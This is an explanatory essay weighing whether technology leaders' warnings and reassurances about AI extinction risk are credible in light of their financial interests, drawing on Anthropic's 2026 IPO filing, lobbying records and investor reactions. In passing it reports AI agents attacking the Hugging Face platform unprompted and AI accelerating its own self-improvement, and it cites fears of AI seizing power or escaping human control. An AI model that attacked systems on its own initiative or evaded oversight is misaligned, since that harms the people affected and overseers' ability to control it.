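# How the Motives of Technology Leaders Bear on the Credibility of Their Claims about AI Risk

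## What technology leaders say about AI risk and what each could gain

Since about 2014, some of the people who fund and run artificial intelligence companies have said that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Other technology leaders, equally close to the subject, say the danger is exaggerated. Each camp tends to explain the other's claims by its motives, saying that those who warn want to sell shares or write the rules, or that those who reassure want to sell chips or keep regulators away. This dispute over motives began soon after the warnings did, but it reached a mass audience only in September 2026.

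On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. Both men said that current models pose no threat of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon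 fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

The following weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then limits on the pace of development agreed among companies in democratic countries, then international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed the idea.

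Journalists asked what the companies had to gain. In *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Outlook India asked why firms that had spent years building these systems were sounding the alarm at that moment, with Anthropic preparing to list its shares and xAI having raised $20 billion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Amodei had already written in his essay that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the firms they should restrain.

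### The warnings since 2014

Little of this was new in substance. Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Altman wrote much the same on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. In March 2023 Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recounts that executives of the major AI companies did not sign that letter, and that Musk was soon reported to be backing his own competitor to ChatGPT. The executives did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*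 (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a chief executive like Altman. In November 2026, after the burst of warnings in September, another came from Meta, which had mostly stayed out of such talk. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

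### Capability, danger and rules

Statements like these usually contain three claims, and a listener can accept one and reject another. The capability claim is that AI will soon be able to do most of what people can do, or more. The danger claim is that such AI may be catastrophic. The rules claim is that governments or companies should therefore adopt a particular measure. Amodei made all three in a 19,000-word essay in January 2026. According to Semafor's summary, he argued that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", that it might seize power itself, serve autocrats or help individuals make bioweapons, and that democracies should control chip exports and require AI companies to be transparent.

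The claim that AI is dangerous depends on the claim that it will be highly capable, at least where the feared outcome is loss of control, because a system that cannot outwit people cannot take over from them. But a leader can predict highly capable AI without calling it dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2025 letter that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone would have their own. Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*, found only a brief remark on safety in the letter.

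The rules claim also depends on the premise that the proposed measure would reduce the danger without unacceptable drawbacks, and people who share the fear disagree about which measures would do so. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Wang proposed almost nothing. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noted that Wang never says in it that Meta will slow down or that the government should make it do so.

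These differences matter because a person can gain from one claim about AI risk and not from another, so anyone who says that Anthropic gains from talk of AI risk has to specify the claim. A ban on better models would take away much of what Anthropic has to sell, but a pace agreed among the leading companies might suit it well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

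### The leaders who reassure

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models. He told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called such warnings irresponsible and "not grounded in science", and said that "we should go as fast as we can" in developing AI, though without releasing unsafe products. He also said that people who want more regulation might have "ulterior reasons", according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance*. He suggested that companies asking for a slowdown, for example, may want protection from liability for harm their products do: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*.

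Huang directly contradicts Coxon, who spoke of the end of the decade, but his denial does not rule out Hubinger's estimate, which covers the ten years to about 2036. Someone could believe both that nothing will happen by 2030 and that the risk by 2036 exceeds 10%. Huang's reply about rules is also separate from his reply about danger. Existing law on product liability and cybersecurity might be adequate for ordinary accidents even if extinction were a real possibility, or inadequate even if it were not.

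Zuckerberg is harder to classify. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical", and his 2025 letter promised abundance and smart glasses. Yet by November 2026 he employed Wang, who was issuing warnings. Wang said that he and Zuckerberg had delayed the release of Meta's Muse model for months over safety, and that Zuckerberg had urged every lab to spend most of its computing power on customers and less on self-improvement. That proposal would also favour Meta, which has billions of users.

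The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error, because a machine has no wants. He sorted the people who call for restrictions into true believers and opportunists who expect to profit from the rules. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI start-ups. David Sacks, another venture investor, who became Donald Trump's AI adviser in 2025, accused Anthropic that October of using fear to capture its regulators. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, thinks large language models, the kind of system OpenAI and Anthropic build, will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that works on a different design.

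### Who gains from which claim

An interest is what a person stands to gain or lose if others believe a claim, while a motive is the person's actual reason for making it. Interests are far easier to identify, and the main ones are listed below.

| Leader and stake | Claim | Gain if people believe it | Loss if people believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI is powerful and dangerous; governments should pace it | A product that looks powerful; a reputation for caution; perhaps a protected lead | Slower releases; tighter state control |
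| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | The industry should pace the frontier | Rivals bear the cost of caution too | Limits on OpenAI's own models; closer scrutiny of its incidents |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | AI may be catastrophic; Amodei is right | Time to catch up with the leaders | The same limits on xAI |
| Alexandr Wang (Meta) | Superintelligence is arriving and may escape control | Meta looks both advanced and responsible | Pressure on Meta to slow down |
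| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Superintelligence is near and will empower individuals | Users for Meta's assistants; buyers for its glasses | Attention from regulators |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Extinction fears are unscientific; existing law is enough | Customers keep buying chips at full speed | Lower demand if complacency leads to an accident |
| Marc Andreessen and David Sacks (investments) | Fear of AI serves those who want to capture the rules | Start-ups avoid the cost of new rules | A harder sell for any company in their portfolios that trades on safety |
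| Yann LeCun (his own company) | Large language models will not reach human-level intelligence | Money and researchers move to other designs | Less money for AI of any kind, if investors draw the wider lesson |

Almost every entry in the third column has a counterpart in the fourth. The conflicting incentives are clearest for the companies that warn about AI risk. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that a company courting investors wants attention to the danger. Peck explained that if AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves, so the expense is no longer optional. But Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told her that some investors fear talk of doom will prompt the White House to take a share of the company, diluting everyone else's holding. These are the impressions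 of a few market professionals, and nobody in the article measured how a warning affects a share price. Still, they show that the claim that warnings help the company needs its own evidence.

Huang's interests also conflict. A public that fears AI may demand limits on the data centres that use his chips. But if belief in AI's enormous power brings money to Anthropic, some of that money goes to Nvidia, and Huang said that his company's value would suffer if AI were unsafe.

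A leader's stake may also result from his belief. LeCun dismissed fears of superintelligence and doubted large language models years before he had a company to finance, and he seems to have founded the company because of those views. Amodei similarly says he started Anthropic on the theory that a careful developer could pull the rest of the industry towards safer habits. Someone who builds a career on an opinion then has an interest in that opinion, and an outsider cannot tell from a list of interests whether the opinion or the interest came first. Not everyone in the dispute has an obvious stake. Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic equity vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

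### Gain, belief and truth

Much of the September argument was about the speakers. Coxon denied a marketing stunt, Hubinger said that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" in the danger, and Huang suspected ulterior reasons. In exchanges of this kind people run three questions together:

1. What does the speaker gain if others believe the claim?
2. Does the speaker believe it?
3. Is it true?

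Each question needs its own evidence. Shareholdings and company filings help show what a leader could gain from a claim about AI risk. Private remarks and choices that required a sacrifice help show whether the leader believes it. Judging whether the claim is true requires looking at what AI systems do and at the arguments about what later systems could do. An answer to one question leaves the other two open. A man who sells smoke alarms gains if a landlord believes that her building is a fire hazard, but he may believe it too, and the wiring may be faulty. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks that warnings about AI work as advertising whether or not anyone intends it, but allows that the risks can be real.

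Coxon's best-known sentence shows how easily readers can confuse the second question with the third. Read literally, it is a claim about what people at AI companies believe, which he was well placed to know because he had worked with them. A reader could accept all of it without learning how likely extinction is. Hubinger's 10% is also one man's judgement. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* noted that no scientific model can currently establish whether the true figure is 0%, 5% or 10%. That counts against Huang's 0% as much as Hubinger's 10%.

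In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two virtues that people need if others are to rely on what they say. Sincerity is saying what one believes, and accuracy is believing what is true because one has taken care to find out. A neighbour who says the pharmacy is open until eight, because it was last year, is sincere but not accurate if it now shuts at six. A mechanic who inspects a car properly and learns that the brakes are sound, but tells the owner to replace them, has accuracy without sincerity.

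Money could also have misled the mechanic himself. Half hoping for a large job, he might have glanced at the brakes and honestly concluded that they were worn. Williams counted wishful thinking and self-deception among the obstacles to accuracy, and neither requires a lie. Huang's remark about ulterior reasons suggests that the warners are insincere. But the head of an AI company may have talked himself into a belief that makes his work seem more important, and a chip maker into one that keeps orders coming. Either could repeat that belief in private with complete sincerity.

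## The view that the warnings serve financial interests

A company that says its product could kill everyone appears to be hurting its own sales. Critics who think the warnings serve financial interests have proposed four explanations of how a warning could earn a company more than it costs. None requires the leaders to be lying, since people who sincerely believe a warning may still voice it only when doing so is profitable. Outsiders can therefore compare each explanation with what the companies do, without knowing what their leaders privately think.

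### Four ways a warning could make money

The simplest explanation is that warning that a product threatens humanity also advertises how powerful it is. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made this argument about OpenAI in July 2026, after the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. He told Hindustan Times that the disclosure was part of a publicity campaign dating back to 2019 and GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full. In his view, OpenAI openly calls its technology dangerous while hinting that it is "powerful and worthy of large investments, and privileged regulatory status". The newspaper added that such talk impresses engineers as well as investors. Coxon himself had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*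 (2026).

Other critics think that talk of distant danger distracts from present harm. In the L.A. Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that people were discussing existential risk again while neglecting systems that armies already use to kill. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, the heads of several tobacco firms agreed to ask for more research whenever scientists found evidence of harm. He argues that AI executives instead point to an enormous future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small, and then present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made.

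The best-known explanation is that costly rules keep out rivals. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the legal shops would be shut. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay, using Prohibition as his example. His Baptists are the people who sincerely believe the warnings, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" without competition from start-ups or open-source developers. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks, who accused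 Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, now talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Finally, caution may make a company look like a safe investment, even if no law passes. Harrison Rolfes, who values private companies for the data firm PitchBook, told the L.A. Times that the calls for caution seemed intended to please investors before the share sales and the midterm elections. Money, chips and cloud contracts go to the firms that look safest, and smaller competitors don't get enough. He described the leading companies as "creating their own wall, and then using the safety as the reason".

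These explanations lead to different expectations about what companies and investors will do.

| How a warning would pay | When leaders would warn | What they would lobby for | How investors would react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | Before share sales and product launches | Nothing in particular, since attention is enough | They would treat the danger as a reason to buy |
| Distant danger distracts from present harm | When legislators take up present harms | Weaker rules on present harms | They would expect fewer lawsuits and fines |
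| Costly rules keep out rivals | When legislators are drafting rules | Rules that a small firm cannot afford | They would expect fewer competitors |
| Caution makes a firm look safe | Before share sales and elections | Voluntary commitments that a firm can advertise | They would pay more for the most cautious firm |

### Warnings and share sales

The timing of events in 2026 fits the critics' view. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales. OpenAI did the same a week later, according to a PitchBook valuation note titled *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026). The warnings multiplied in September, Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

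But there were other reasons for alarm in the summer of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, and some of the leaders who spoke up had no public offering ahead of them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, before Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, and Meta has been public since 2012. Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything its chief executive says will come shortly before a share sale. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

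The same men's statements before earlier funding rounds are more informative. As Lovely (2024) pointed out in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. The only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs. Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. In October 2024 Amodei published 14,000 words on how good the world could become with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely suspects that growth brought investors, lawyers and regulators whom frightening talk would upset, though he allows that both men may have changed their minds. Either way, the heads of the two companies sounded cheerful while raising money in 2024 and alarmed while preparing to sell shares in 2026, so the need for money does not by itself explain the alarm.

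The posts by Coxon and Hubinger are also hard for the critics to explain. State of AI, a trade site, argued that no bank selling shares in a company worth up to $2 trillion would want a headline in which the head of alignment research says there is no plan. Companies preparing a listing must also observe a quiet period, when the law restricts what they may say to promote the shares. Anthropic cited those rules when it declined to answer questions about the prospectus from the columnist Michael Hiltzik for the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Amodei's essay, which appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, is easier for the critics to explain, because it was deliberate and turned a week of bad news into an argument for his company's approach.

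### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote its prospectus for potential investors, so it is a good test of whether warnings of danger help sell shares. In it, the company says that advanced AI systems may "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, weaponize them or give them a high degree of autonomy. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) wrote that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes.

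Readers can easily make too much of those pages, because the law gives every company a strong reason to list each danger it can think of. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the company's filing misstated an important fact or left out one that it should have disclosed. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The directors, the officers who signed and the banks that handled the sale are also liable, unless they can show that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

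Companies have reason to list too many risks rather than too few, because investors may sue over an omitted danger that came true, but nobody sues over a listed danger that never arrived. Warnings also protect a company's forecasts, since American courts tend to reject complaints about a hopeful prediction if specific cautions accompanied it. A careful lawyer will therefore cut unsupported boasts and add a risk whenever in doubt. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length of a risk section shows very little on its own. By Mills's count, Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but that of Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, ran to 50,400.

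Much of the text is defensive boilerplate of this kind, and lawyers hedged the company's goals as thoroughly as its warnings. Hiltzik found the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, along with a statement that Anthropic cannot assure anyone it will achieve that purpose. The company also could not easily have left out extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recalled that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and an investor who lost money after a disaster would have quoted that estimate in court if the filing had omitted the risk.

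The wording of the warning therefore matters more than its presence. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, concluded that Anthropic mentions the risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats most failures of alignment as prosaic. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary that draws on Politico, Anthropic says that researchers and policymakers have warned of threats to humanity's existence. Nolan did find an acknowledgement that people "within our organization" share the concern. But when Anthropic discusses models that develop too quickly for its safety measures, it lists the consequences as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational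 harm". State of AI had predicted on 9 September that Anthropic would translate Hubinger's fear into the language of regulation, reputation and liability.

Anthropic could have emphasized extinction in its prospectus, which was written for buyers, but it was milder there than its own staff had been on X. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction sells shares. A critic can reply that investors had already read the alarming version in the newspapers, at no expense to Anthropic and without exposing it to a lawsuit. That may be so, but then the prospectus doesn't support the critic's view either. The founders' letter to shareholders does contain a trace of the sales argument, where they write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They present danger there as a measure of power, much as Thickstun described.

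The prospectus makes a much firmer case for capability. According to Mills, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on building the best models and that this could conflict with safety. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it needs to avoid losing to its rivals. In September, Amodei had cited the same process as a reason to slow the industry down. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus rules out Anthropic slowing down alone. Yet on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may have meant that Anthropic would hold back a particular model if its safety were in doubt. Nothing that journalists and Mowshowitz reported from the prospectus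 suggests that buyers of the shares should expect slower growth.

### How investors responded

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest such sale on record. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting all the shares it has promised to employees and others.

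Ninety-three pages of risks plainly did not deter investors. But nobody can observe what Anthropic's shares would have sold for without the warnings, and a rise of 17% is ordinary. By Ritter's long-running count, the average first-day gain for American offerings since 1980 is a little under 20%. Other news was also affecting AI stocks. Vijay Valecha of the brokerage Century Financial, speaking to The National, cited worries about valuations, the rising cost of infrastructure and Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia.

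Rolfes's own valuation note offers a more direct check on his theory that caution attracts investors. He scores AI companies out of ten on how efficiently they use capital, the quality of their revenue, their independence in computing power, their governance, and how well protected they are from competitors. Safety is not a criterion, and he assigns no value to Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic scored 8.2, xAI with SpaceX 5.0 and OpenAI 4.8, although the leaders of all three have warned about AI. Rolfes rated Anthropic's protection from competitors at 9.0 because of Claude Code, a programming tool that large customers have built into their systems and would find expensive to replace. He treats the company's legal duty to balance its mission against profit as a question about governance. He wrote the note in June and may have seen matters differently by September.

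One line in his tables supports the critics' view that claims about extreme AI attract money. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a laboratory that says it will build safe superintelligence and nothing else before then. It had no revenue and scored 2.3, the lowest of the five companies, yet investors had valued it at $32 billion. They must have been paying for its people and for what those people might build. But the claim that attracted them was about capability, and no one can tell how much the word "safe" added to the price.

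A reputation for safety can also earn a company money by attracting customers. Ortutay reported that Anthropic seeks business customers by emphasising safety, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over its rivals largely to an early focus on such customers. A bank that buys an AI model wants one that will not leak its records or delete its files. A company can advertise this far more modest kind of safety without mentioning human extinction.

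### The lobbying record

If the warnings were a way of shutting out rivals, the companies that warn should be asking for strict rules and accepting the cost of complying. OpenAI seemed to do so in May 2023, when Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. But Time magazine reported that June that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials since 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and withdrew the remark within days.

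Two California bills then tested the companies' views. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have made them liable for certain catastrophic harms. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, as Lovely recounts, and so did Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and wrote in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements.

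OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with the theory that it wanted costly rules. Anthropic's conduct fits the theory better, but the laws it favoured are a poor way to exclude small competitors. Suppose that complying with a law costs $10 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue, but about 0.02% for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by late May 2026. A law that applied to both companies would create the barrier that Andreessen fears. But SB 1047's threshold was $100 million in training costs, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The start-up would have fallen below both thresholds. The bills might still have hurt it indirectly, for instance by discouraging a large company from releasing a model that the start-up hoped to build on.

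Chinese laboratories are another group of rivals, and they are more exposed. They publish open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run, and charge much less than Anthropic for access to them. In July 2026 the developer Z.ai charged $4.40 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from its GLM-5.2 model, while Anthropic charged around $25 for the same amount from Claude Opus 4.8, according to Hindustan Times. A developer cannot withdraw or shut down copies of a model that other people already have, so a rule requiring developers to be able to do so would burden open models far more than Anthropic's. Amodei's proposed controls on chip exports would also slow these competitors. He may have good national security reasons for the controls, but they would still benefit Anthropic financially.

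Companies have previously taken positions that match their products. A reader of Lovely's article pointed out that GitHub, Microsoft's platform for hosting open-source code, had argued against regulating open-source AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, argued that the most powerful models should not be open.

The proposals of autumn 2026 fit the theory that companies want to look cautious while giving up little. Conrad Stosz used to lead the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some companies' models. He told the L.A. Times that the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the center. Stosz now works for a firm that might do such audits, so he knows the problem but also has a stake in how it is solved. A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted would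 have gone further than voluntary audits but would also have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than the federal bill it resembled and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing. In response to such suspicions, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company has been calling for regulation for several years.

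Much of the industry's lobbying, however, opposes binding rules. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged lawmakers in a joint letter not to "drive innovation overseas". Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman was therefore helping to fund the campaign against binding rules while president of a company that has warned about extinction. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. If spending reflects how companies and investors see their financial interests, more of them expected to benefit from fewer rules.

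### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 is also the best evidence for the theory that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, while his company was trying to soften the EU's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination and other everyday harms. Kayser-Bril emphasises the timing, noting that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's wording in a September 2023 speech, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States, and later pushed to weaken the Act.

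The rest of his chronology is weaker. He begins with the open letter of March 2023, which the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. The Act passed in 2024 with its bans and its duties on high-risk uses intact, and legislators had added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Concern about catastrophe therefore brought OpenAI more regulation in Europe. The Commission did not propose to delay and loosen parts of the Act until November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and it gave competitiveness and simpler rules as its reasons.

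The theory has not held up well psychologically either. In a study published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which already worried them more. This weakens the assumption that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about others. But an experiment with headlines cannot show how parliaments divide their time or what editors choose to print, which is part of Shoker's complaint.

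Shoker's complaint fits Anthropic least well, because the neglected subjects in the L.A. Times report include mass surveillance and the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had started a public fight over both in early 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a group that campaigns on AI safety, fears that the companies' talk of pacing is a different kind of diversion, one that uses up the political will Coxon's resignation had created and so prevents stronger measures against the danger the companies describe.

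### The political price

That fight has been expensive for Anthropic, which refused to let the American armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose because that would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the prospectus describes possible "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and possible delays in customers' purchases.

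According to Newsbeast, Anthropic also tells investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfair treatment in government contracts and visa problems for employees. The company adds that powerful politicians, regulators and industry figures have already criticised its executives' statements. Trump has called the talk of a risk to humanity a "hoax" that helps China. People who want strict rules are also critical. Hiltzik has described the industry's proposals as self-regulation under another name, and Kokotajlo thinks they are too lenient on the companies.

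Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began over what customers may do with Claude. A company could refuse to supply autonomous weapons while thinking extinction impossible, so the quarrel shows that Anthropic has given up income for some of its principles, but not what the warnings themselves have cost it. The political hostility that Anthropic describes to investors is more relevant, because it stems partly from what its executives say about danger. Nobody has measured the losses from either the quarrel or the hostility against the gains. Investors knew about both when they valued the company at $1.75 trillion.

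### Executives who do not warn

In December 2024, Lovely noted that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms that stood to gain from the growth of AI. If fear of extinction served the industry, their leaders should have been spreading it. He reviewed their public statements and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

The others mostly dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, but the broadcaster's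 narration presented this as a remark about disinformation and fake images. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against the claim that warnings financially benefit a particular kind of company. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon had enormous profits and established products in 2024, so they had little need to impress investors with the power of something they had not yet built. OpenAI and Anthropic did need to, though Lovely thinks this was no longer true by the time he wrote. Wang, a senior executive at Meta, has since issued a warning too, in a post of November 2026.

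In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) goes further and calls the stories about advertising, distraction and regulatory capture clearly false. One of his reasons is that people without a financial stake give the same warnings. Of 1,580 AI researchers who answered a survey in 2024, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. He adds that Amodei and others gave these warnings before they had companies. Both points make it unlikely that anyone invented the danger to sell something, but the companies could still profit from repeating a warning that they and many academics believe.

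He also argues that such a plot would be remarkably foolish. The record mostly supports him on extinction. Anthropic told the public that its product might destroy humanity, and then had to use milder language with investors, fight the government in court and explain that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have claimed, as Zuckerberg did in 2025, that superintelligence was in sight and would be good for everyone. That would advertise the same capability and give legislators less reason to intervene. Regulatory capture is the exception, because a firm cannot easily ask for protective rules without first describing a danger.

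### Which companies gain from which claims

In Anthropic's case, the financial explanation is most convincing for claims about capability and for particular rules. Investors paid for the best models, and the company would benefit from limits on cheap open-weight competitors, a federal law that overrides state laws, and a pace of development agreed while it is ahead. Its general reputation for care probably helps it win business customers and hire people like Coxon. The statement that AI may kill everyone looks like a by-product of that reputation, and its value on the stock market is uncertain and perhaps negative.

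OpenAI endorsed alarming statements that placed no obligations on it and resisted several laws that would have. One would expect this of a company that wanted credit for caution without legal restrictions. Its pauses in training during 2026 are evidence against this interpretation, because they delayed products it could have sold. Musk's companies would gain if their rivals slowed down, but he was warning about AI before xAI existed, and he supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to his own company.

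The same reasoning applies to those who offer reassurance about AI risk. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied in line with their interests, and they face fewer of the conflicting pressures that Anthropic faces.

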